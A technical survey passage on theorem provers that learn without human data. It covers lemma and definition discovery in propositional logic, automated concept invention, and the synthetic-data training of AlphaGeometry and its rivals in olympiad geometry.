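Because Minimo's library is fixed, every proof has to start from the axioms. Mathematicians save the facts they prove as lemmas and give long expressions short names. A prover that can do neither soon gets stuck, because proofs from the axioms tend to get longer much faster than its search improves.

Suppose a trained prover gives each correct move a probability of 0.7. A proof of 100 moves takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts. If the proof splits into ten parts of ten moves each, and the prover can save each part as a lemma, every part takes about 35 attempts and the whole proof about 350, although the prover also has to work out which ten parts to look for.

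### How much lemmas and definitions save

Lemmas can make a proof exponentially shorter. Suppose a prover is given P(0) and the rule that P(x) implies P(x+1), and has to prove P(2³⁰). Applying the rule one step at a time takes 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. A prover that can save lemmas applies the rule twice and saves the result, that P(x) implies P(x+2). It applies this lemma twice to get from P(x) to P(x+4), and so on. After 30 doublings, it has a lemma that proves P(2³⁰) from P(0) in one step.

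Definitions do the same for statements. The prover built by Ota and colleagues writes every formula with just two logical symbols, the arrow and ⊥, which stands for a falsehood. Without an abbreviation, "A if and only if B" becomes

((A → B) → ((B → A) → ⊥)) → ⊥

which contains A twice and B twice. Now let F₁ be "p if and only if q", let F₂ be "F₁ if and only if q", and continue in the same way. Each formula contains the previous one twice, so F₃₀ contains 2³⁰ copies of p when written out in full. With definitions, it takes 30 short lines. The prover's network reads at most 1,024 symbols, including both the goal and the stack. F₇ already has 1,271, so seven layers are enough to make a statement that the network can't read. Minimo has a similar limit, since it discards any conjecture that is still unfinished after 150 tokens.

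Real mathematics has many more layers than this. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the entries in Mathlib would be if every name were replaced by what it stands for until only Lean's basic symbols remained. The library is about 300 layers deep, and each layer roughly doubles the expanded length. The longest entry would have about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols when expanded. As written, entries are typically 50 to 120 tokens long, and those many layers above the basic symbols are hardly longer than those just above them.

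Most of this saving seems to depend on having named theorems as well as definitions. Aksenov and colleagues found little compression when they kept only the names of definitions. That is encouraging for researchers who have focused on lemmas, but we can't tell from symbol counts whether anyone would have thought of the theorems without the definitions.

Lemmas and definitions don't help everywhere. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of proving that no assignment of true and false satisfies a long logical formula. Mathematicians believe that for typical formulas of this kind, the shortest proofs are exponentially long, whatever abbreviations a prover invents. A growing library therefore helps only in parts of mathematics where the same patterns recur.

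### A library grown from three axioms

In Ota and colleagues' system, each attempt at a proof lasts at most seven moves. A seven-move proof uses axioms four times and modus ponens three times, so there are at most 405 such proofs, or 471 with the shorter ones included. The network therefore can't find more than 471 theorems with the original moves, however well it is trained, and any others have to come from lemmas.

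The system works in generations, each of which begins with random play and has 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts. Every theorem the system reaches goes on a list called the goal buffer, and later attempts take their goals at random from this list. The network trains on the proofs of all these theorems through hindsight relabeling.

At the end of a generation, the system chooses a few theorems from the goal buffer to keep as lemmas. It first discards every theorem that is a special case of another. For example, it discards (A → B) → (A → B), which is A → A with A → B in place of A. This filter would also remove statements like e · (g⁻¹)² = (g⁻¹)², which made Minimo's conjectures look deeper than they were.

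The system then ranks the remaining theorems by how hard they are to prove again. If a theorem has been the goal n times and the network proved it m times, its score is

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

and the lowest scores win. The formula acts as if the system had already seen one success and one failure, so that a theorem doesn't rise to the top after a little bad luck.

| Record of the theorem | Plain success rate | Score |
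|---|---|---|
| Never chosen as a goal | None | 0.50 |
| Failed 2 times out of 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Failed 20 times out of 20 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Proved 18 times out of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The idea is that a theorem is hard to do without if the system found it once but can't reliably find it again. Each chosen theorem becomes a new move that puts a copy of the theorem on the stack, just as Ax1 does with the first axiom. Because this changes the list of moves, the next generation uses a new network trained from random weights.

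Over six generations, the system added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 lemmas, for a total of 38. The first 20 raise the upper limit on the number of theorems provable within seven moves from 471 to about 1.4 million, and all 38 raise it to about 14 million. A seven-move proof can use four lemmas, each of which may have a seven-move proof that uses four earlier lemmas. By the sixth generation, a seven-move proof could therefore expand to as many as 8,191 moves from the axioms.

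Two of the lemmas that Ota and colleagues list show how this works. Thm1, ¬A → (A → B), means that anything follows from a contradiction. Thm2 is the second axiom with an extra assumption D added. Together they give a short proof of A → (¬A → B):

| Move | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Ax1 | P → (Q → P) |
| 2. Thm1 | ¬A → (A → B) |
| 3. Thm2 | (E → (F → G)) → (D → ((E → F) → (E → G))) |
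| 4. MP | D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) |
| 5. Ax2 | (H → (I → J)) → ((H → I) → (H → J)) |
| 6. MP | (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)) |
| 7. MP | A → (¬A → B) |

Each of the two lemmas has a seven-move proof from the axioms, so without them the same proof has 19 moves.

In this example, adding 38 lemmas also increases the prover's choice of moves from four to 42. There are about 230 billion seven-move sequences with the lemmas and about 275 billion 19-move sequences without them, so the lemmas barely help a blind search. A network that gives each right move a probability of 0.5 needs 128 attempts on average to find the seven-move proof and 524,288 to find the 19-move proof. Lemmas are valuable only if the prover also learns when to use them, and having many useless lemmas makes that harder.

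The system found tens of thousands of theorems, including nine (30%) of the 30 textbook problems that Ota and colleagues used as a test. GPT-5-high, OpenAI's 2025 model at its highest reasoning effort, proved about 23% of the problems when asked for proofs in the same formal system.

The comparison is unfair, and Ota and colleagues don't present it as fair. The language model had one attempt at each problem, while the new system made more than a million attempts in total and received credit for any test problem it came across. The results mainly show that the problems are awkward to prove from these axioms, even for a model with extensive knowledge of logic.

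GPT-4o and the GPT-5 versions also solved more of the problems when Ota and colleagues added the lemmas to the prompt as extra moves. GPT-5-high proved A → (¬A → B) with Thm1 and Thm2 after failing without them. Some of the useful lemmas are familiar to logicians, but others, like Thm2, look pointless until they are used in a proof. Since people had no part in choosing the lemmas, these results are good evidence that a system can find useful ones without human examples.

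So far the evidence covers only propositional logic. Ota and colleagues leave first-order logic and set theory, where most mathematics takes place, to future work.

### Which lemmas are worth keeping

Ota and colleagues' ranking would keep a useless theorem if it was hard to prove again and wasn't a special case of another theorem. In *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to reward usefulness directly by adding two tests to Minimo's training loop. The tests check whether later proofs reuse a theorem and whether having it available makes the prover more likely to find proofs.

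The second test can identify a lemma that is rarely useful but helps a lot when it is. Suppose the prover's chance of finding a certain proof in one attempt is one in a million without a lemma and one in a thousand with it. A simple count would record one use, the same as for a lemma that saved one easy step.

Kasriel and colleagues trained their model from scratch in arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory. They measured the results by intrinsic usefulness, which is how often the prover uses its lemmas, and extrinsic usefulness, which is how useful a language model judges them to be. They report that the system produced many theorems that did well on both measures.

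A builder can compute the intrinsic measure from the proofs alone, but the extrinsic measure depends on a model trained on human text, so it partly measures whether the theorems look like ones that people value. As long as that model only grades finished theorems, its grades don't affect the prover. If a builder used the grades to choose the prover's training data, the prover would be influenced by human mathematics. Ota and colleagues' test with GPT models also involves human text, but a checker tests whether the lemmas helped, so it doesn't matter how impressive they look.

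Older work had already shown that a program can pick out useful lemmas, at least from human proofs. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) searched the libraries of HOL Light and Flyspeck, a large formal proof about the densest way to stack spheres. These proofs contain millions of small intermediate results, and people had named only a tiny fraction of them. Kaliszyk and Urban estimated how useful each result would be and added the best ones, up to millions of them, to the library. This made automatic provers significantly stronger. They also used a learned method to select relevant facts, which is badly needed with a library of that size.

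A neural network can also learn to predict usefulness. In *Learning the intrinsic value of theorems*, Vallander (2026) had a program derive theorems at random and labelled each one by whether it later helped to derive a "beautiful" theorem. Networks trained on these labels could tell the useful theorems from the others, and they helped the program find more beautiful theorems. But Vallander defined beauty, so a person still decided what the theorems should be useful for.

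A system's library can grow without helping the system. LEGO-Prover, which uses a language model to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones, saves lemmas for later use. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) reports that LEGO-Prover doesn't directly reuse these lemmas and does no better than asking the language model repeatedly with the same amount of computation. A fair test should therefore remove the library and use the saved computation for more attempts. For Ota and colleagues' system, the test should also allow attempts longer than seven moves, because the version without lemmas can't succeed otherwise.

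### Why definitions are harder than lemmas

Nearly all this work is about lemmas. Every successful proof search produces a theorem that might be worth saving, and the checker guarantees that it is true. This check provides the signal that makes self-play possible in formal mathematics, but there is no such signal for definitions, because they can't be true or false. For example, a checker will accept a definition that gives a name to numbers that are 7 more than a square, and any number of others like it.

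A prover could state and prove the same theorems without an ordinary definition as with it. The definition helps only later, by making statements shorter and by leading to theorems that somebody would otherwise not have thought of. If training rewards finished proofs, the reward for introducing a useful definition may take a long time to arrive.

Mathematicians often describe definitions as the hard part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a former research mathematician, recalls a theorem in algebra that was easy to state and prove once the right concepts were in place. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the language for it. Other mathematicians later adopted that language, and it ended up in a 700-page book.

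Minimo uses only the definitions in its axioms. Ota and colleagues' system doesn't invent definitions either. Even "and" and "or" are abbreviations that the researchers expand before giving a formula to the prover.

### Programs that invent concepts

The best-known early attempt is the Automated Mathematician (AM), which Douglas Lenat developed in the 1970s. It explored elementary set theory and number theory, rediscovering several well-known ideas, including prime numbers. It also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. As Poesia and colleagues point out, AM didn't try to prove its conjectures. It evaluated them using a set of principles and the examples it had collected.

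Those principles came from Lenat, who gave AM a set of 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for what to try and what to count as interesting, so it is hard to say how much of the discovery was AM's. A rule to look at extreme cases, for example, draws on a lot of mathematical experience even if it never mentions primes.

A later program called HR used a small set of general rules for building concepts, along with hand-written measures of how interesting the results were. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, extended this approach in an environment called FERMAT. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it sends conjectures in number theory to Z3, an automatic prover. The definition rules can lead from multiplication to prime numbers in a few steps. This is one possible route:

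| Rule | New concept |
|---|---|
| Starting point | x times z equals y |
| Exists: ask only that some z works | x divides y |
| Size: count the x that work | The number of divisors of y |
| Compose: combine with "equals" | y has exactly n divisors |
| Specialize: set n to 2 | y has exactly two divisors, so y is prime |

None of these rules mentions primes. But at each step the program could have done many other things, such as counting the numbers with 17 divisors, and most of the resulting concepts are worthless. The program needs a score for choosing which concepts to develop further.

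Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write such scores as short Python programs. A score received a higher reward if it led the system to more of the concepts, conjectures and theorems that the researchers took from an introductory textbook. An evolutionary search kept the best programs and prompted the language model for improved versions. In a variant called EvoAbstract, a language model also picked out useful pieces of code from the best programs for later programs to reuse.

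The number-theory runs had 180 textbook targets. The table gives the average number found per run, with a 60-second limit on each.

| How the system chose what to develop | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Prefer concepts built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Scores written by GPT-4o in one go | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Evolved scores | 10.2 | 22.4 |
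| Evolved scores with reusable pieces (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 |

The system developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors from the smaller starting point, and powers and primes from basic arithmetic. It often got stuck after finding primes, because by then it had collected so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes. Even the best scores overrated equality, which led to many empty statements.

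GPT-4o was presumably trained on a great deal of number theory, but the scores it wrote in a single attempt were only slightly better than chance. Most of the improvement came from testing scores against the textbook. The textbook targets therefore matter more here than the language model's general knowledge, and a system without human mathematics would have to replace them. The simple preference for concepts built in few steps doesn't need these targets, and it nearly doubled the random result. Some of this gain may come from the test, since elementary textbooks are full of simple concepts.

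DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, invents definitions for computer programs. It writes programs to solve a set of tasks, looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions, and turns a piece into a new named function if this makes the whole collection shorter. The network that guides its search then learns to use the new functions. People don't specify which functions to invent, but they supply the tasks and the starting functions, and both influence which patterns recur.

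*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024) makes the same principle a goal for all of mathematics. Bengio and Whitammer propose that a good library is short but leaves many provable statements only a few steps away. They expect a system with this goal to invent definitions without prompting, because naming concepts makes a library shorter.

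Naming an expression saves more symbols the longer the expression is and the more often it occurs. If an expression of 20 symbols appears ten times, it takes up 200 symbols. With a one-symbol name, the ten uses take up ten symbols and the definition 21, for a total of 31. Naming an expression of three symbols that appears twice saves nothing, because it takes up six symbols either way.

| System or proposal | How it gets new concepts | What people supplied |
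|---|---|---|
| AM | By following heuristics | 243 heuristics, which also say what is interesting |
| DreamCoder | By naming code that recurs | The tasks and the basic functions |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | By applying nine rules, guided by a learned score | The rules, Z3, textbook targets and pretrained language models |
| Bengio and Whitammer | By naming whatever makes the library shorter | An idea, not yet a system; people would choose the logic and axioms |

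### Where good definitions come from

If Bengio and Whitammer are right, a prover could find good definitions by measuring compression in its own proofs, without knowing anything about people. They acknowledge that nobody can compute their goal directly, since it involves every provable statement, so they suggest approximations, such as counting how often the system uses a theorem. Aksenov and colleagues' measurements fit this view, because the mathematics people have chosen to formalize compresses extremely well.

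A theorem with a high compression score isn't necessarily good mathematics. Aksenov and colleagues consider one measure that divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, with both written using all available names. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very high, but so would the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, for a large enough k. A few symbols can describe an enormous k, while every proof of the statement needs at least roughly √k symbols, whatever definitions are available. There is one such theorem for every k, and a conjecturer trained on this measure might produce little besides these theorems, though hardly anyone would want a collection of them.

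Aksenov and colleagues propose correcting for this with a version of PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A theorem would then earn credit when other valuable theorems depend on it. They also warn that rewarding short notation could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compares several measures with mathematicians' choices. One test used the theorems that Mathlib's contributors list as a file's main results. The figures below show how often each measure ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subject, where 50% is chance.

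| Measure | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 58% |
| Length of proof compared with length of statement | 69% |
| Number of layers beneath the theorem | 73% |
| A language model that sees only the statement | 76% |
| All features known when the theorem is proved, combined | 78% |

These results give some support to both sides. No single measure is enough, and later use, which Bengio and Whitammer suggest as an approximation, is the weakest in the table. But the combined features, which are mostly structural, did slightly better here than a language model trained on a lot of mathematics. This suggests that much of what mathematicians find interesting is visible in the formal material.

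But Gangloff needed thousands of human choices to learn how to weight the features. A prover without human mathematics could compute many of the features but wouldn't know the weights. The study also covers only theorems, not definitions. And a measure that predicts human interest poorly may still help a prover. For example, the fact that a + 0 = a is useful in many proofs, although nobody would list it as a main result.

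Other mathematicians doubt that structure can be enough. Bessis quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze as saying that "it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". According to Scholze, mathematicians have to find the problems where progress depends on a new concept. Bengio and Whitammer partly accept this objection, noting that counting, measurement and the study of nature have often motivated new mathematics. But they reply that many theorems first studied for their beauty later turned out to be useful.

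Scholze's remark doesn't rule out self-play, because a prover that sets its own problems also has problems to learn from. But they need to be the right problems. A system trained only on identities about groups will form concepts that shorten proofs of those identities. Nothing would lead it to develop probability theory unless its own mathematics required it, whereas gambling and insurance gave people a reason to.

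Some of the disagreement comes from two different standards for a good definition. If a definition is good because it helps a prover find proofs, a builder can test it without considering human interests, by removing it and counting the proofs the prover loses. If it is good because people understand it, or because it describes something in the world, a prover with no world knowledge can't recognize that. Such a prover might build an efficient library that mathematicians can't read, and the library would probably lack many concepts that engineers need.

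Hobson's plan for such a prover avoids the problem by having people type in the definitions. The prover then starts with the concepts its users care about and only has to find the lemmas. The drawback is that the definitions also give it information about what people have considered worth naming. The definition of a limit or a real number reveals little about the world, but the definition of a particular computer system or machine could reveal much more.

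## Training on synthetic problems in olympiad geometry

In plane geometry, researchers have tried something like Hobson's arrangement, with people writing the definitions and a program generating the problems. The best-known result is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained its neural network from random weights, without any human problems or proofs (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024).

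The system also includes a powerful deduction engine. During a proof, the network only suggests extra points to add to the figure, and the engine does everything else. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned much geometry.

### The deduction engine

The engine starts with the facts given in a problem and keeps deriving new ones. Some follow from geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". For example, if four points lie on a circle, then certain angles they form are equal. Other facts follow from algebra. If four lengths satisfy a/b = b/c and d/c = a/d, then b² and d² both equal ac, so b = d. The engine finds such equalities by taking logarithms, which turn ratios into differences like log a − log b, and solving the resulting linear equations.

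The rules and the algebra alternate until neither produces anything new, usually within seconds. The process has to end because a fixed number of points allows only a limited number of statements of these kinds. Ten points, for example, give 120 sets of three that might lie on a line, 210 sets of four that might lie on a circle, and 990 pairs of segments that might be equal.

But the engine can't add points to the figure, so it fails on some easy problems. Given a triangle ABC with AB = AC, it can't prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If someone adds D, the midpoint of BC, the proof takes two steps:

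1. AB = AC, BD = DC, and both small triangles have the side AD. The sides of ABD and ACD therefore match, so the angles ABD and ACD are equal.
2. D lies on BC, so these are also the angles ABC and ACB.

An extra object like D is called an auxiliary construction. Finding a useful one is often the hardest part of an olympiad problem, because there are infinitely many points to choose from and most don't help.

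### Turning random figures into problems

To learn which points to add, the network needs many problems whose solutions depend on an added point. Trinh and colleagues make these problems backwards, starting from figures that already contain the extra points:

1. A program constructs a random figure one object at a time.
2. The engine deduces every fact it can about the figure.
3. For each fact, a procedure called traceback works backwards to find the premises and steps that the proof needs.
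4. If the proof uses a point that isn't needed to state the problem, the program moves that point from the premises to the proof.

Suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and an unrelated point F on AC. The engine deduces that the angles at B and C are equal. Traceback shows that the proof used AB = AC and the definition of D, but not F, so the program drops F. Because the conclusion involves only A, B and C, which can be drawn without D, the program also removes D from the premises and makes "let D be the midpoint of BC" the first step of the solution. The resulting problem is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, given only that AB = AC.

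Nobody had to think of adding D, because it was already in the figure by chance. As in hindsight relabeling, the program chooses the theorem after finding its proof, but here it also leaves part of what the proof needs out of the theorem's statement. Trinh and colleagues point out that Firoiu and colleagues' generator can't introduce new objects in this way.

The program also has to check that the hidden points are necessary. It removes different sets of them and reruns the engine. If the engine still finds a proof, the program leaves those points out. Without this check, many solutions would include unnecessary constructions.

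Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises, using 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on its olympiad test problems.

Training on synthetic geometry problems isn't self-play in the strict sense, because the generator gets no feedback on which problems the network can solve and so doesn't make them harder as the network improves. The network learns by imitating machine-generated proofs, as it might learn from a collection of human ones. This method avoids the instabilities of training a conjecturer, but it can't concentrate on problems at the edge of the network's ability.

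### What the network added

During training, the network first learned to reproduce all 100 million proofs, then continued with only the 9 million that needed auxiliary constructions. The engine first tries to solve a new problem without the network. If it fails, the network suggests a construction and the engine tries again with that construction added to the figure. A search keeps up to 512 partial solutions and adds constructions for up to 16 rounds.

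The test, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 that people translated into the system's language. None of them appeared in the synthetic data.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules and algebra, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules and algebra, with human-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
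| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training stage | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second training stage | 23 |

By the same measure, the average IMO gold medallist solves 25.9 of these problems and the average silver medallist 22.9. GPT-4, a language model with far more general knowledge, added only one problem to the engine's score, while the specialized network added 11.

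The first stage, which the paper calls "pretraining", used only synthetic proofs and no human text. Skipping this stage lowered the score by four, even though most of those proofs contain no auxiliary constructions. One likely reason is that the network learns from them what the engine can already do, and an added point is useful only if the engine can finish the proof with it.

AlphaGeometry could work with much less training data or a much smaller search. It still solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data, and also when trained on all the data but limited to eight partial solutions at a time instead of 512.

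One of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that its solution to a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. AlphaGeometry has no small independent kernel like Lean's to check its deductions, so invalid ones can enter the training data as well as the final proofs.

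### AlphaGeometry 2 and the comparison with pretraining

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the original AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem from the 2024 olympiad within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version, while AlphaProof worked on the other problems.

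Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, give slightly different figures of 84% and 54%, or 42 and 27 problems out of 50. They made several changes:

- The formal language can now describe moving points, linear equations between angles or lengths, and questions that ask for a value. It covers 88% of the problems, up from 66%.
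- The engine is about 300 times faster, taking 3.4 seconds on a set of hard problems where the old one took almost 20 minutes. It can also handle two names for the same point, which lets it prove that two differently constructed points coincide.
- There are about 300 million synthetic theorems, based on figures up to twice as large, and half of the proofs need auxiliary constructions.
- Several networks search at the same time and share the facts that the engine proves along the way.

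The score rose from 25 to 30 on the 30 problems from the original test, and from 2 to 12 on the other 20. The old language couldn't express most of those 20, so a large part of the improvement came on problems that the original system couldn't attempt.

Chervonyi and colleagues also compared two models with 3.3 billion parameters, both trained on the synthetic geometry. One was a Gemini model already trained on public mathematics datasets, and the other started from random weights. The pretrained model made better predictions at first, but after 200 billion tokens their predictions were equally good, and the two did about equally well on the 50 IMO problems.

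This is unusually direct evidence that a prover can do without pretraining, because the two models were the same size and had the same geometry data. But the result may not extend beyond this setting. The network had a narrow task and hundreds of millions of examples, so general mathematical knowledge may have had little to add.

Pretraining did help in another way. The two kinds of model suggested somewhat different points, so they solved more problems together than separately. The full system combines them, so its score of 42 is for a system that includes pretrained weights. A simpler version, which the paper describes as using the original AlphaGeometry's setup, solved 38. Elsewhere, the paper uses that phrase to mean training from scratch in the geometry language, so 38 is probably the safer figure for a prover that never trained on human text. Google DeepMind's announcement describes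 the 2024 model as trained from scratch, which suggests that the pretrained models added little to the score.

Chervonyi and colleagues also translated the training data from the geometry language into English, and this made no difference to the score. Replacing a vocabulary of a few thousand symbols with Gemini's 300,000 tokens made no difference either. Developers can therefore keep ordinary words out of the system without weakening it, at least in geometry.

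Pretraining seems much more useful where training problems are scarce. InternGeometry, from *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), starts from a pretrained language model and solves 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports 22 of the original 30 problems for a pretrained mathematics model that trained on 100,000 synthetic problems. AlphaGeometry needed 20 million synthetic problems to solve 21. These systems differ in other ways too, but the results fit the view that pretraining mainly reduces the amount of synthetic data a prover needs. Builders can generate geometry problems almost without limit, so they can use more computation to make up for a prover's lack of world knowledge.

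### How far a prover can get without a network

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, proves geometry theorems by pure algebra. It gives each point coordinates and writes the premises and the conclusion as polynomial equations. For example, to prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, it can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point at (x, y). The third point lies on the circle, so x² + y² − 1 = 0. The angle is a right angle if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Multiplying this out gives the first equation, which proves the theorem.

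For harder problems, Wu's method eliminates variables by dividing polynomials. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds except possibly in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. In principle, the method can settle any geometric statement that can be written as equations, but the polynomials may become too large for the computer's memory.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it with other software on a laptop and solved 15, all but one of them within five seconds. Their software couldn't express four of the 30 problems. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without the neural network, solved 21. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

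Duan and colleagues also added points but chose them without a neural network. Their engine is similar to AlphaGeometry's but about 20 times faster. By adding points at random and making thousands of attempts at each problem, they solved 25 of the 30, matching AlphaGeometry's reported result.

The full method, HAGeo, makes better guesses by calculating the coordinates of everything in the figure and looking for points with some unexplained property, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle already in the figure. A midpoint would not usually lie on that circle, so the coincidence suggests a fact worth proving. HAGeo chooses mostly among such points and solved 28 problems using only ordinary processors.

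| Method | Neural network | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | No | 15 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25, or 24 without the faulty proof |
| Random points with a faster engine | No | 25 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

Thirty problems, many of them fairly easy by olympiad standards, can't distinguish the best systems, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings. HAGeo solved 263 of them with 2,048 attempts per problem, adding random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177.

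AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to run on a single machine and kept only 16 partial solutions at a time. In the original experiments, cutting that number from 512 to eight reduced its score from 25 to 21. If the full search helped by the same proportion here, AlphaGeometry would solve about 210 problems, roughly the number solved with random points. It also used its own slower engine, so the test doesn't show which system chooses better points. A fairer test would connect AlphaGeometry's network to HAGeo's engine.

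In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a newer neural system solved 278 of the 409 problems in this collection, more than HAGeo solved with 2,048 attempts but fewer than the 287 HAGeo solved with 8,192.

The strongest argument for learning comes from problems that need many extra points. In one unused IMO problem from 2009, AlphaGeometry 2 added 13 points, most of them centres of circles through three other points. Chervonyi and colleagues knew of no earlier solution that avoided heavy calculation or proof by contradiction. If a random search has one chance in 100 of choosing each useful point, it needs about a million attempts to find three and 10²⁶ to find 13. HAGeo adds at most six points per attempt.

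TongGeometry, a system from *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), also solved all 30 problems. To solve the two hardest, it needed a second network that estimates how promising a partial solution is.

But even a well-trained network depends on search. Of the 26 IMO problems where AlphaGeometry 2 needed extra points, its networks solved only two with their most likely suggestion, and nine with 32 suggestions and no further search. Learning seems to matter for the hardest problems, but a fast engine and thousands of guesses account for most of AlphaGeometry's performance.

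### Grading the human inputs

| Human input | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | None in training | None in training |
| Proofs | None | None |
| Library | Geometric definitions and rules of deduction | The same, for a wider range of problems |
| Tactics or solvers | An engine that applies the rules and solves linear equations | A faster engine |
| Pretrained weights | None | None in some of its networks; mathematics datasets in others |

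The training data is a little less independent of human problems than the table suggests. The program that draws the figures has commands for standard objects, such as the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. Trinh and colleagues credit these commands for the many well-known theorems that the random figures led to. The figures randomly combine objects that geometers have found interesting over two thousand years, which may be one reason a prover learns more from them than it would from Hobson's random formulas.

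The engine's rules contain even more human knowledge, and training the network doesn't add to them. AlphaGeometry 2 could express but not solve two problems that involve more advanced techniques, such as inversion, which turns a figure inside out around a circle. The engine has no rules for these techniques, and solving the problems without them would take longer proofs and more points added to the figure.

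The original AlphaGeometry, however, was trained without general world knowledge. Its network has a vocabulary of 757 tokens and was trained only on geometry. It is one of the best examples so far of a prover that is strong by human standards but contains no information about people, although it can only do geometry.

### Newer systems use general language models

By 2026, olympiad geometry no longer required a specialized system. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks at that year's IMO, which included geometry. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how the leading systems moved from formal engines to proofs in ordinary language.

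Other researchers have returned to formal proof using pretrained models. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to plan a proof in Lean and pass suitable parts to computer algebra software. Lean's kernel checks the result, so a mistake like the one in AlphaGeometry's 2020 solution wouldn't get through.

They applied the system to 43 past IMO problems, which it first translated into Lean. It proved 29 of the translated statements and found counterexamples to the other 14. Those 14 were false as written, often because the translation had left out something a diagram makes obvious. For instance, "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on segment BC or anywhere on the line through B and C. After experts corrected the 14 statements, MechGeo proved them all.

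AlphaGeometry avoids many of these difficulties because its language is narrow and its programs construct an actual figure for each problem. Someone still has to translate each problem into that language, and a prover that knows only geometry can't do this itself.

### Why the method has stayed in geometry

Trinh and colleagues list four things their method needs in any subject: a formal version of its objects, a way to sample random premises, a deduction engine, and a traceback procedure. They describe auxiliary constructions in other parts of mathematics and show how an olympiad inequality fits the same pattern. But plane geometry has several properties that make the four components much easier to build.

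One feature of geometry that the method relies on is that the engine can derive everything its rules allow from a set of premises and then stop. In number theory, the premise that n is even implies that n², n³, n + 2 and infinitely many other numbers are even. An engine can't deduce all of these, so it needs a way to choose what to deduce, but people had hoped the network would learn how to do that from the data the engine generates.

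Premises are also easier to sample in geometry than in number theory. Building a figure one point at a time guarantees that the figure exists. Random conditions on whole numbers often contradict each other or leave almost nothing to study. For example, if n is a positive odd number and n + 1 is prime, then n must be 1.

The program can also use a drawing to quickly test for false statements, because two lengths that aren't equal in general will almost never be equal in a random figure. Testing examples is less reliable for statements about whole numbers. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 41².

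The missing ideas are also simpler in geometry. An auxiliary construction is usually a point that a short command can specify. In number theory, the missing idea may be a stronger statement to prove by induction, and in analysis it may be a function with unusual properties. Traceback can hide such an object to make a training example only if the generator has already produced it, and a random generator would rarely produce a useful one.

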